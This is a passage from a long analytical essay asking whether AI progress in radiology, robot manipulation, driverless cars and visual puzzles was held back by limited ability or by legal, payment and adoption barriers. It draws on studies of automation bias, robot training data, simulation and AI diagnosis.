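Rare diseases are another example of the long tail, and they are difficult for AI because there are few scans to train on. If a condition appears in one scan in 100,000, a hospital group with a million scans has about ten examples. A radiologist may have seen the condition only once, in a textbook, but can often recognise it from a description. General models have an advantage here because their training data also includes textbooks.

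An AI tool that receives only today's image also lacks the earlier scans and clinical details that radiologists use to tell similar-looking findings apart. A small lump in the lung that hasn't changed in three years is probably harmless, while one that has doubled in diameter in six months may well be cancer. A white patch on a lung suggests pneumonia in someone with a fever, but might be scarring in someone who has had radiotherapy.

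Newer systems are starting to remove these limits. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that can use earlier scans and clinical information in its drafts. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) calls a Chinese system reported in *Science* the first expert-level general imaging AI. Aidoc, which sells narrow tools, has built First Read to draft whole reports and studied it on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. First Read is still investigational, as Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) notes, so hospitals can't yet buy it for routine use.

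Even an AI that read images perfectly would not do a radiologist's whole job. According to Mousa, diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, supervise it, discuss results with other doctors and teach. Some perform procedures, such as guiding a needle into a tumour while watching it on a screen. The share of time spent on diagnosis varies a lot between jobs, though. Jeff Chang, a doctor who co-founded the company Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, or one every few minutes. AI could replace much more of that job than of the average one.

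### Why AI advice often fails to help

Experiments show that radiologists often misjudge when to believe an AI, which makes it harder to benefit from using both. A radiologist and an AI should do better together than apart because they make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford gives the example of an AI that finds 95% of the lumps in a set of lung scans and radiologists who find 90%. If their misses were independent, the two together would overlook only 0.5%.

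Breast screening gave an early sign that software might not help radiologists find more cancers. American clinics adopted an older kind of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid extra for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without the software. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it. The study was not a randomised trial, but a large benefit would have been hard to miss in so many mammograms.

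*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested a modern neural network, which was much stronger than that earlier software. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the network's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The network was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while the patient's history did.

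Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the network's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion. The radiologists also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image, so agreement made them more confident than it should have. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both.

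Doctors can also trust AI too much. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms that came with ratings supposedly from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

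These results are compatible, because a doctor can ignore good advice on one scan and accept bad advice on the next. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive, suggests having tools report how confident they are and monitoring how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. A radiologist who accepts 99% of the results from a tool that is right 95% of the time is probably not checking them carefully.

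Relying on AI may also weaken doctors' skills. The Decoder describes a Polish study of colonoscopies, which use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they started using AI regularly, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

AI advice does sometimes work. In September 2026, Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* reported that an algorithm helped radiologists find more brain aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in arteries. A small aneurysm is easy to overlook but fairly easy to confirm once someone points to it, so the radiologist can check the advice quickly. MASAI may instead have succeeded because the AI decided how many radiologists should read each mammogram, which saved work whether or not they followed its advice.

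### Law, liability and payment

Regulators have approved most imaging AI only to assist doctors. US federal law, for example, requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Mousa notes that developers who improve a model may also need new approval. However, the FDA now lets them get some planned changes approved in advance.

Payment rules matter at least as much. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurers, pay for reading a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A hospital that removed the doctor would save a salary but lose the fee that pays for it. If it keeps the doctor and adds AI, it usually has to pay for the software itself, which makes sense only if the software saves enough of the doctor's time or prevents enough costly mistakes.

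It is also unclear who would be responsible if an AI missed a tumour with no doctor involved. Gans reports that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a faulty system could harm many patients before anyone noticed, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients. Gans regards this as a real risk rather than red tape. Insurers can handle many small, independent losses much more easily than one fault that causes many losses at once.

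A few systems are allowed to report some scans without a doctor. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to write reports on chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal. It sends the rest to a radiologist.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) estimated how much work software could save radiologists by reporting normal chest X-rays on its own, using X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. The software flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays and missed one of the 617 with a critical finding. To miss so few, it could clear only 120 X-rays, 28% of the normal ones and 7.8% of the total, so radiologists would still have had to read the other 92%. The saving would be larger in a clinic with healthier patients, since 72% of the X-rays in this study were abnormal.

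### Why demand for radiologists grew

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, but there still aren't enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the recruiting platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists reports a 32% shortfall of senior radiologists, according to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*.

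American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa's slightly earlier figure of $520,000 was 48% higher than in 2015, but most of that increase was inflation, since consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period.

Radiologists are in short supply mainly because doctors are ordering more scans. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, or about 3% a year. Rad AI's software, which drafts the conclusions of reports, saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. On a ten-hour shift, about three years of caseload growth at that rate would use up the time saved.

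AI probably causes little of the growth in scans through price alone, although some people argue that it contributes because cheaper scans lead doctors to order more of them. If reading accounts for a fifth of the cost of a scan and AI halves the reading time, the scan becomes 10% cheaper. The number of scans would have to double for radiologists to spend as many hours reading as before, and a 10% price cut is very unlikely to cause that, especially when insurance pays most of the bill.

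Faster results could matter more. A doctor who has to wait two weeks for a report may treat the patient without a scan, but will order one if the report comes within an hour. Where there is already a queue, any time AI saves goes into shortening it. Jessie Gommers, the lead author of the final MASAI results, said in a statement quoted by AJMC that AI could free radiologists for other work and so might shorten waiting times. Still, an ageing population and wider insurance coverage would have raised American demand for scans without any AI.

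Reading images faster also creates more related work, such as discussing results and following up unexpected findings. Scanners still need imaging technologists to operate them, and Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 technologists.

Growing demand would not protect radiologists' jobs forever. If AI took over all the image reading, which is a third of the job, and the rest of the work stayed the same, hospitals would need about a third fewer radiologists. That would roughly cancel out Britain's current shortage. In a country with enough radiologists, it would mean job losses unless demand kept rising.

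### Legal barriers or limited ability?

Some people blame legal barriers, and American radiologists do have unusually strong protection. Patients cannot legally get a diagnosis from an AI company instead, public insurers won't pay for a diagnosis made without a doctor, and a hospital that let AI diagnose patients alone would risk a lawsuit. Under these rules, radiologists would keep their jobs even if AI read every scan better than they did. Their continued employment is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do, and Gans goes too far in treating their success as reassurance for other professions.

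The rules may exist partly because the systems aren't good enough. No large trial has shown that an AI working without a doctor can read the full range of a hospital's scans as safely as a radiologist. Europe certified ChestLink once its makers had evidence for one narrow task, which suggests that regulators will approve AI systems when the evidence supports them.

If the legal and financial barriers disappeared tomorrow, hospitals could probably stop having doctors read some normal chest X-rays, and perhaps the mammograms with the lowest risk scores, though MASAI did not test that. For most other scans, they would have single-purpose tools or a general model that is often right but too confident when it is wrong, so they would still need nearly all their radiologists. Limited ability is therefore the bigger obstacle for most of the work, and legal barriers matter most for the simplest scans.

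The evidence is shifting towards the legal explanation, because general models went from 30% on RadLE to nearly matching radiologists' accuracy on its successor within about a year. The rules may also have slowed the technology itself. As long as a doctor has to sign every report, a company can earn money from a tool that makes the doctor slightly faster, and has little reason to pay for the large, expensive trial that would show whether the doctor is necessary.

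## How much did missing data and missing simulators slow progress?

A shortage of data was probably the main reason progress on robot hands was slow, and practice in simulators, the usual substitute for real data, worked badly for them. In driving and medical imaging, developers had plenty of ordinary examples but too few rare ones. The visual puzzles stalled for other reasons.

### The 100,000-year data gap

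Chatbot developers found most of their training text already on the internet, but robot developers need recordings that pair video with the robot's motor commands, and someone has to make those. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Ken Goldberg, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of the difference: a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view a large model's training data, while the largest set of teleoperated robot recordings came to about one year.

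The conversion relies on a typical reading speed, which *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) gives as 300 words a minute, with 1.3 tokens (words or pieces of words) per word. Someone reading nonstop at that speed would read 390 tokens a minute, or about 205 million a year. In 100,000 years they would read about 20 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a large language model.

A year of reading is hard to compare with a year of robot video, though. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* starts instead from a robot's output, which it assumes is one useful token per video frame, or ten a second. At that rate, a robot would have to work continuously for about 6,300 years to produce two trillion tokens, the amount used to train Meta's older Llama 2 model. It raises this to 70,000 years because no robot collects useful data every second. But each frame contains hundreds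 of tokens, and nobody knows how many are useful. If ten were useful instead of one, the gap would be a tenth as large.

Goldberg thinks robots will need even more data than chatbots because movement is more complicated than language. He told 80,000 Hours that a sentence is a one-dimensional string of words from a vocabulary of about 20,000, while a hand has about 20 ways to move. But if a hand has 20 joints with ten positions each, it has 10²⁰ possible postures, which is fewer than the 3.2 × 10²¹ possible strings of five words from that vocabulary. Counting possibilities also doesn't show how many examples a network needs, because most postures and most strings of words are useless.

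The estimate could also be far too high. Robot foundation models learn to recognise objects from web data, so they need robot data mainly for movement. A robot that only packs boxes also needs much less data than a general-purpose one.

### Where more data came from

Generalist trained GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of recorded manipulation. That is about 57 years, or 0.06% of the 100,000 years.

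Teleoperation could close the gap only with an enormous workforce. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg points out that eight hours of work yield eight hours of data. The 100,000-year gap is 877 million hours. If each operator recorded 2,000 hours a year, closing it in ten years would take about 44,000 full-time operators. At $30 an hour, they would cost about $26 billion, not including the robots. The largest technology companies could afford that, but the data might not produce a general-purpose robot.

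Companies found cheaper sources of data. In the table, the figures for the two oldest collections come from AI Engineer (2025), and the figure for Dyna Robotics comes from *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

| Recordings | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment, pooled from many laboratories | 3,800 | 0.4 |
| Physical Intelligence's first six months | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Ambi Robotics, robots sorting parcels | 200,000 | 23 |
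| GEN-0, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Dyna Robotics, first-person video of people, August 2026 | 1,000,000 | 114 |

Ambi, which Goldberg co-founded, records its robots while they work for customers. He favours using conventional engineering to make a robot reliable enough to sell, then letting it learn from its own work, as Waymo's taxis do. But Ambi's robots learn mostly about parcels from this work, even after handling 100 million of them.

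The largest training datasets are recordings of people. GEN-1's base model learned from workers wearing inexpensive recording devices and used no robot data. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026), the roboticist Eric Jang writes that he used to think home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now thinks a model can learn general skills from other recordings and then need only a little data from the robot it will control. By his rough estimate, a leading company in 2026 has millions of hours of first-person video and hundreds of thousands of hours from handheld grippers, but only tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation.

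The shortage of teleoperated data is therefore still nearly as large as Goldberg said, but it matters less than he expected. Generalist went further in November 2025, declaring that robotics was "no longer limited by data". That claim was premature, because GEN-1 did much better five months later with nearly twice as much data, although improved algorithms also helped.

### Will data solve robotics?

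*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate on this question that closed a major robotics conference in Atlanta that May. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the arguments.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake made the case for data. Rus argued that equations work well in controlled settings, but no one can write equations covering tasks such as folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes, though no one had programmed it to.

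Aude Billard, Frank Park and Leslie Kaelbling defended mathematical models. Billard said robot data is scarce and tasks vary endlessly, so a system that learns from more data without built-in structure may be brittle. Kaelbling worried about systems that work well until they suddenly fail, which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Animesh Garg wanted to combine mathematical models with learning from data.

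Results since then favour Rus and Tedrake on how robots acquire new skills. Kaelbling's objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns rare failures, and we can learn little about those from a 99% success rate at folding boxes. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Goldberg accepts that learned systems will eventually beat conventional engineering but doubts that investors will wait.

### How much does more data help?

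In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much first-person video of people helps a robot with human-like hands. They trained versions of a model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, then gave each version 100 robot demonstrations for most of the test tasks. The tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

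The score includes partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot succeeded 71% of the time. Picking up one card earns 0.5 even if the robot never puts it in the holder. The improvement is still impressive, because software had to estimate the hand movements from the video and its estimates were noisy. Goldberg had considered such estimates too unreliable for robot learning.

A small amount of precise data made the large video collection much more useful. Zheng and colleagues added 50 hours of video of people and four hours of video of robots doing similar tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints. The model then scored 0.88 at folding a shirt after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Versions trained without either the large collection or the small matched one failed.

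At larger scales, each gain takes much more data. Dyna's model scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% on a set of 14 tasks when trained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video. Progress on a single task can be much more abrupt. The model never turned a lockbox key with up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million.

Precision is where extra data helps least. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had simulated robots learn three tasks at different tolerances. The number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, N, followed the rule

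log N = m / (P − c) + n

Here P is the tolerance, c is the tightest tolerance the system can reach, and m and n are constants. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit.

For pushing a peg into a hole, c was 2.35 mm. The fitted curves imply that cutting the failure rate by a factor of ten takes about 25 times as many demonstrations with 10 mm of clearance. With 4 mm, it takes about 180,000 times as many, so collecting more data is not a practical solution on its own.

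Better equipment and demonstrations lowered the limit, c. It rose to 3.85 mm without a camera on the robot's wrist and fell to 1.27 mm when the demonstrations showed the peg going straight in, without small corrections at the edge of the hole. Nobody has confirmed the rule on real robots. If it holds, a company that wants precise assembly should improve its cameras before it hires more teleoperators.

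### Why simulated practice often fails for hands

A simulator could in principle provide unlimited practice. Its physics engine, the program that computes how things move, divides time into steps of a few milliseconds or less. At each step it adds up the forces on every object and applies Newton's laws:

new velocity = old velocity + (force ÷ mass) × time step

new position = old position + new velocity × time step

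This works well for an object in the air. When two objects touch, the engine must also find the points of contact and calculate the forces that keep them from passing through each other. Engines commonly treat hard objects as perfectly rigid and describe the friction between them with one or two numbers. But real packaging bends, and friction changes with moisture, dust and tiny scratches.

A small error in these forces can make a grasp fail. A robot might learn in simulation to hold a half-kilogram bottle with 4.5 newtons per finger, slightly more than the 4.1 it needs if the friction coefficient is 0.6. If the real coefficient is 0.5, it needs 4.9, so the bottle slips and hangs at an angle the robot never practised with. That makes the next movement more likely to fail too. The loss of performance when a system leaves the simulator is called the sim-to-real gap.

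One remedy is domain randomisation, or varying the simulator's settings during training. If the friction coefficient varies between 0.3 and 0.9, the robot has to learn a grip that works across the whole range, which probably includes the real bottle's friction. OpenAI's robot hand learned to turn a Rubik's cube this way. The disadvantage is that a robot that can't detect slipping acts too cautiously, because it has to grip every bottle as if it were slippery. Randomisation also can't prepare a robot for effects that the simulator omits, such as the bending of a rubber fingertip.

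The other remedy is to measure how real objects move and correct the simulator until its objects move the same way. *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen et al., 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to do this from videos. Across seven tests of properties such as friction and bounciness, a standard engine's default settings were off by 119.4% on average. Correction reduced the average error to 4.2%.

Gu and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to build simulated copies of real scenes for robots to practise in. They trained a robot on 60 real demonstrations of each of five precise tasks, such as fitting a gear and tightening a bottle cap. The robot then got the same amount of further practice either in reality or in one of three simulators. The table shows the average success rate on the real robot over 150 trials.

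| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 53% |
| Further practice in reality | 85% |
| Further practice in the new simulator | 91% |
| Further practice in two rival simulators | 60% and 65% |

The six-point lead over real practice could be chance, but simulated practice clearly helped, perhaps partly because the simulator placed objects in a wider range of positions. Accuracy mattered a great deal. One rival simulator reproduced the gears without teeth, and practice in it didn't help the robot fit them.

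The variety of simulated worlds also mattered. When Gu and colleagues trained a policy to stack cups, adding demonstrations in the same worlds eventually stopped helping much, but increasing the number of worlds from 10 to 1,000 kept improving results in new simulated scenes, even with the total number of demonstrations fixed. These are tabletop tasks, and the comparison with real practice started from real demonstrations, so simulators have not replaced real data. But for rigid objects, simulators are now much less of an obstacle than in 2019.

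### Why walking was easier

Legged robots learned to walk in simulation years before robot hands got comparable results. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich trained a dog-sized robot called ANYmal to walk, run and get up after a fall. Their simulator modelled the robot's motors badly, so they recorded a few minutes of real leg movement and trained a small network to imitate the motors. In 2022, ETH researchers reported that ANYmal had climbed a hill near Zurich in 31 minutes, compared with the 35 minutes posted on signs for human hikers.

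Simulation also made training very fast. In 2021, researchers from ETH Zurich and Nvidia simulated thousands of ANYmals at once and taught them to walk on flat ground in under four minutes.

Walking involves contact too, but it is usually simpler and tolerates more error. The robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, and engineers can measure its body once, whereas a hand keeps touching new objects. A foot that lands two centimetres off target rarely matters, and the robot can correct its balance with the next step, but a peg two centimetres from its hole doesn't go in. Flying involves even less contact, and simulation has also worked well for racing drones.

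The learning methods for walking and for OpenAI's hand were similar, which supports the view that contact was a large part of the problem. But the comparison isn't perfect, because solving a Rubik's cube with one hand is also much harder for people than walking.

### Simulated traffic

The physics of ordinary driving is fairly easy to simulate because a car should touch only the road. By 2020 Waymo had driven about 15 billion miles in simulation, compared with 20 million on public roads. Simulating other road users was harder.

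The simplest driving simulator replays recorded traffic. Suppose new software brakes two seconds earlier than the car did in the recording. The driver behind would normally slow down too, but the replayed car follows its old path and hits the test car from behind. The simulator then records a crash that probably would never have happened on a real road.

Developers therefore train simulated drivers to react as people do, which requires much of the same knowledge as the car's prediction program. If the simulated drivers give way too readily, the car can learn to merge too aggressively and still get good results in simulation. Drunk and reckless drivers are also hard to simulate accurately because recordings of them are relatively scarce.

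A learned world model replaces much of the hand-built simulator with a network that predicts what the sensors will record next, given what the car does. In 2023, the British company Wayve described one trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. In February 2026, Waymo announced one that is based on a Google DeepMind model and can generate lidar readings as well as video. Nvidia has applied the idea to robots with DreamDojo, which was trained on 44,000 hours of human video, according to VentureBeat.

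World models make it easy to simulate a car in a flooded street or in front of an escaped animal. But a simulated scene can look realistic even if the cars and people in it don't behave realistically. A network trained on very few near-collisions has little basis for predicting which way the other driver would swerve.

### How far does scarce data explain the slow cases?

People learn these skills from far less data than AI models do. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours and that almost anyone can learn to teleoperate a robot arm within hours. People take in only about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, compared with tens or hundreds of trillions for a leading AI model.

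According to the essay's author, self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of learning how the world works. Evolution doesn't explain the gap as an equivalent of early training, because the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to store what a large network learns. The genome could, however, specify a very good way of learning. Data was therefore scarce only because neural networks learn so inefficiently. A much better learning method could also have ended these stalls, but nobody had one.

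Scarce data explains most of the slow progress of robot hands on picking, packing and folding. GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate on tasks where a network with no earlier training averaged 19%. A lack of data explains less of the slow progress on finer work, where poor sensors and hands also limit robots.

Ordinary driving data was not the main bottleneck for driverless cars. By 2020, when Waymo opened its service in Phoenix, Tesla's customers had driven about three billion miles using its driver-assistance software, about 150 times Waymo's total on public roads. Yet Tesla did not remove its safety monitors until 2026. The companies differ in many other ways, but a shortage of ordinary miles can't explain why Tesla was later. Realistic simulated drivers and data on rare events were scarcer, which probably slowed the whole industry.

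Medical imaging was also short of usable data. Hospitals hold huge numbers of scans, but privacy rules make it hard to pool them, and many scans lack reliable labels. By 2017, developers had enough chest X-rays to train a network on common findings, but they had too few examples of rare diseases, and their scans came from too few hospitals and types of scanner.

Scarce data explains less of the slow progress on visual puzzles than in the other domains, because a computer can simulate the puzzles perfectly and generate as many as a developer wants. Training on generated puzzles raised later scores, but the main obstacle was that AI systems couldn't test possible solutions on each new puzzle.

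## Could the AI not do the task, or was it not put to use?

The AI could not do the task in three of the four cases: driving until 2020, robot hands until now, and the visual puzzles. In radiology, AI has been held back by its limited ability as well as by laws and payment rules. Systems were ready but unused for only a few narrow kinds of scan reading.

A capability stall and a deployment stall look alike from outside, because in both a person is still doing the work. Four tests help tell them apart, though each can mislead.

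### Four tests

The most direct test is a blind trial, in which the system and skilled people get the same ordinary cases and judges mark the answers without knowing whose they are. If the system does as well as the people, something other than ability is probably keeping it out of use.

But a trial can leave out what makes the real job hard. Epic, an American hospital software company, sells a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to Second Thoughts. Trials are also usually too small to catch rare failures. A system that makes no serious mistakes in 500 cases could still make one in every 170 cases.

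Another test is whether use spreads quickly where the rules are loose, as it should if the law is the obstacle. But people also adopt tools that don't work. Many American clinics adopted the older mammogram software, which did not help radiologists find more cancers. And places with loose rules may lack money or equipment, so slow adoption there doesn't prove that a system is bad.

Another test is whether performance kept rising while use stayed flat, which would suggest that something other than ability was holding use back. This is the weakest test because in many jobs an AI is little help until it reaches a certain level of performance. Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to read a scan, and checking an AI's report means reading the whole scan again. An AI that is right 90% or even 99% of the time saves no time if the doctor still has to check every report. Once it is reliable enough that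 nobody has to check it, it saves all ten minutes. Use would stay near zero for years and then jump, even if the AI improved steadily. So it matters more whether performance had passed the level the job needs than whether it was rising.

A final test is whether the developers keep a person watching the system where no law requires it. If they do, they probably don't trust it yet, because they know its faults better than anyone and would usually save money by removing that person. But some companies keep people on to record training data or reassure customers, and others remove them too early, as Cruise did.

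### Verdicts as of December 2026

| Field | Capability stall | Deployment stall |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2007 to 2020; continuing on snowy roads and in other conditions where no service has proved itself | Partly, since about late 2023, in cities much like those Waymo already serves |
| Robot hands | 2018 to now in homes; ending for repeated factory tasks | Not yet |
| Visual puzzles | 2019 to 2024 for version 1, and until 2026 for later versions | None |
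| Medical images | 2016 to now for the full range of scans | Since about 2023 for some normal chest X-rays, and since January 2026 for the second reading of mammograms |

For driving, the best evidence comes from Arizona, which put few restrictions on driverless cars. Waymo was testing there with nobody at the wheel in 2017 and had strong commercial reasons to open the service quickly, but the general public could not get a ride until 2020. Texas was similarly permissive, but Tesla kept safety monitors in its taxis there until January 2026.

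Nobody can run a blind trial of driving, but crash records provide much the same evidence. By late 2023 they showed that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers. Since then, the pace of expansion has depended more on permits and building a fleet, so driving has partly shifted from a capability stall to a deployment stall. The shift is only partial because Waymo's slow preparation in each new city also tests whether the cars can cope there.

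It is legal to use a robot to fold laundry at home, but almost nobody owns a robot that does this. Companies that sell robot labour employ remote staff to step in when the machines fail, although they aren't required to. Both facts suggest that the robots lack the ability to do the work on their own.

The other two tests are less informative about robot hands. RoboArena's blind trials include no people. Success rates rose quickly from 2024 to 2026 while household use stayed tiny. A reliability threshold explains this gap better than a deployment stall does, since a robot that fails at one household job in four saves its owner little trouble. In factories, the cost of changing a production line may soon matter more than the robot's skill.

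The puzzles are the clearest case of AI being unable to do the task. Anyone could submit a coloured grid as an answer without permission, and there was a large prize for a program that worked.

The evidence is most mixed in radiology. Developers' caution is hard to interpret, because a company selling in the United States would have to keep a doctor involved however good its product was. Evidence from places with looser rules is more informative. In 2021 the World Health Organization said that software could replace human readers in screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis with chest X-rays. That task is narrow, and in many poor countries nobody would otherwise read the X-ray. Regulators have not allowed this for a hospital's full range of scans, even where radiologists are very scarce, most likely because the software is not good enough. If a large trial showed that a general model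 could read such scans safely on its own, any delay after that would be a deployment stall.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In general medicine, it is too early to say whether AI cannot do the job or is just not being used. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations that each open with two or three sentences about the patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and provides only what the system asks for. If the system orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, this second model makes up a plausible result, because answering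 "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, who rank the most likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered expensive tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

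In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These huge leads don't settle whether the system could do a doctor's job. The physicians were generalists working alone, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. None of the journal cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. The system also received the findings in words, so it never had to examine anyone or read a scan.

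A smaller study used the records of real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The lead was much smaller than Microsoft's, though the model was also older. On the forum Hacker News, gpm objected that emergency doctors don't diagnose patients from notes alone, so the task is artificial for them.

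AI can therefore probably out-diagnose a generalist who has the same written information, but nobody knows whether it can do so with a patient in the room. Microsoft plans to test this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. Microsoft has not given a start date. If the system does as well there as in the simulations but hospitals still don't use it, that will be a deployment stall.

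### Why the line blurs

Reliability is part of capability, so people can agree on how often a system fails and still disagree about whether it can do the job. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after a serious technical failure, so the suspension is not a clear case of a regulator holding back a car that worked. Whether Cruise's cars "could drive" depended on how rare such failures had to be.

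Using a system also supplies training data that improves it, as happened with Weave's laundry robots. A rule that keeps a system out of use also keeps its developer from learning how it fails, so a stall in deployment can prolong a stall in ability. To get that experience, a developer has to put the system to work before it is fully ready, usually with a person watching.

Sometimes a model has the ability to do a task, but the software around it keeps it from fully using that ability, as the plain harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Neither kind of stall describes this case well, because the model had the ability and no law or lack of trust blocked its use.

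### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect that AI will usually be adopted slowly. They compare it with electricity and the internet, and predict that it will transform the economy over decades.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, application and adoption. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Someone then has to turn the method into a product, people have to choose to use it, and finally organisations and laws have to change around it. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models led to AI code editors, which people then began using to make simple apps.

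Each stage depends on feedback from the later ones, so a laboratory can't get far ahead on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor think use in safety-critical fields lags decades behind the technology, because nobody can test a complex system in every situation it will meet. They also distrust benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which is language models' greatest strength, and is a poor measure of the ability to practise it.

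"AI as Normal Technology" uses Epic's sepsis tool as one of its main examples of why safety slows adoption, but the tool fits that argument less well than it seems to. Hospitals were already using it when it missed most sepsis cases, so they had adopted it too quickly, and the problem was the tool's lack of ability.

Driving fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better, though most of the delay came before the cars were ready to adopt. A public service opened in one city 13 years after the 2007 race, and reaching 14 cities took about six more years. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the cars spent much of those 13 years on public roads with safety drivers, so development and use were never really separate.

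Critics answer that AI is spreading faster than a normal technology would. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Instagram and Netflix took years, and that the revenue of the major AI companies grew more than tenfold in the following two years.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that counting users exaggerates how much people rely on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that about a year after reasoning models came out, less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7% of paying ones used them on a given day. This is good evidence that people can ignore a better tool, but a company can quickly remove this kind of barrier by making the better model the default.

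Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, are a bigger problem for the essay. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so people there are using it for the core of their work. Adoption is easier in programming because programmers need no licence, tests catch many mistakes and bad changes are easy to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about safety-critical fields could still be right, but their general expectation of slow change looks weaker.

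Second Thoughts suggests two reasons why AI might keep spreading faster than earlier technologies. A flexible enough AI could fit into existing jobs, so firms would not have to reorganise around it. A few firms or countries that adopt it early could also outcompete the cautious ones. *AI as Normal Technology* replies that safety concerns will still limit the pace of adoption, through the law, customers' preferences and companies' fear of being sued.

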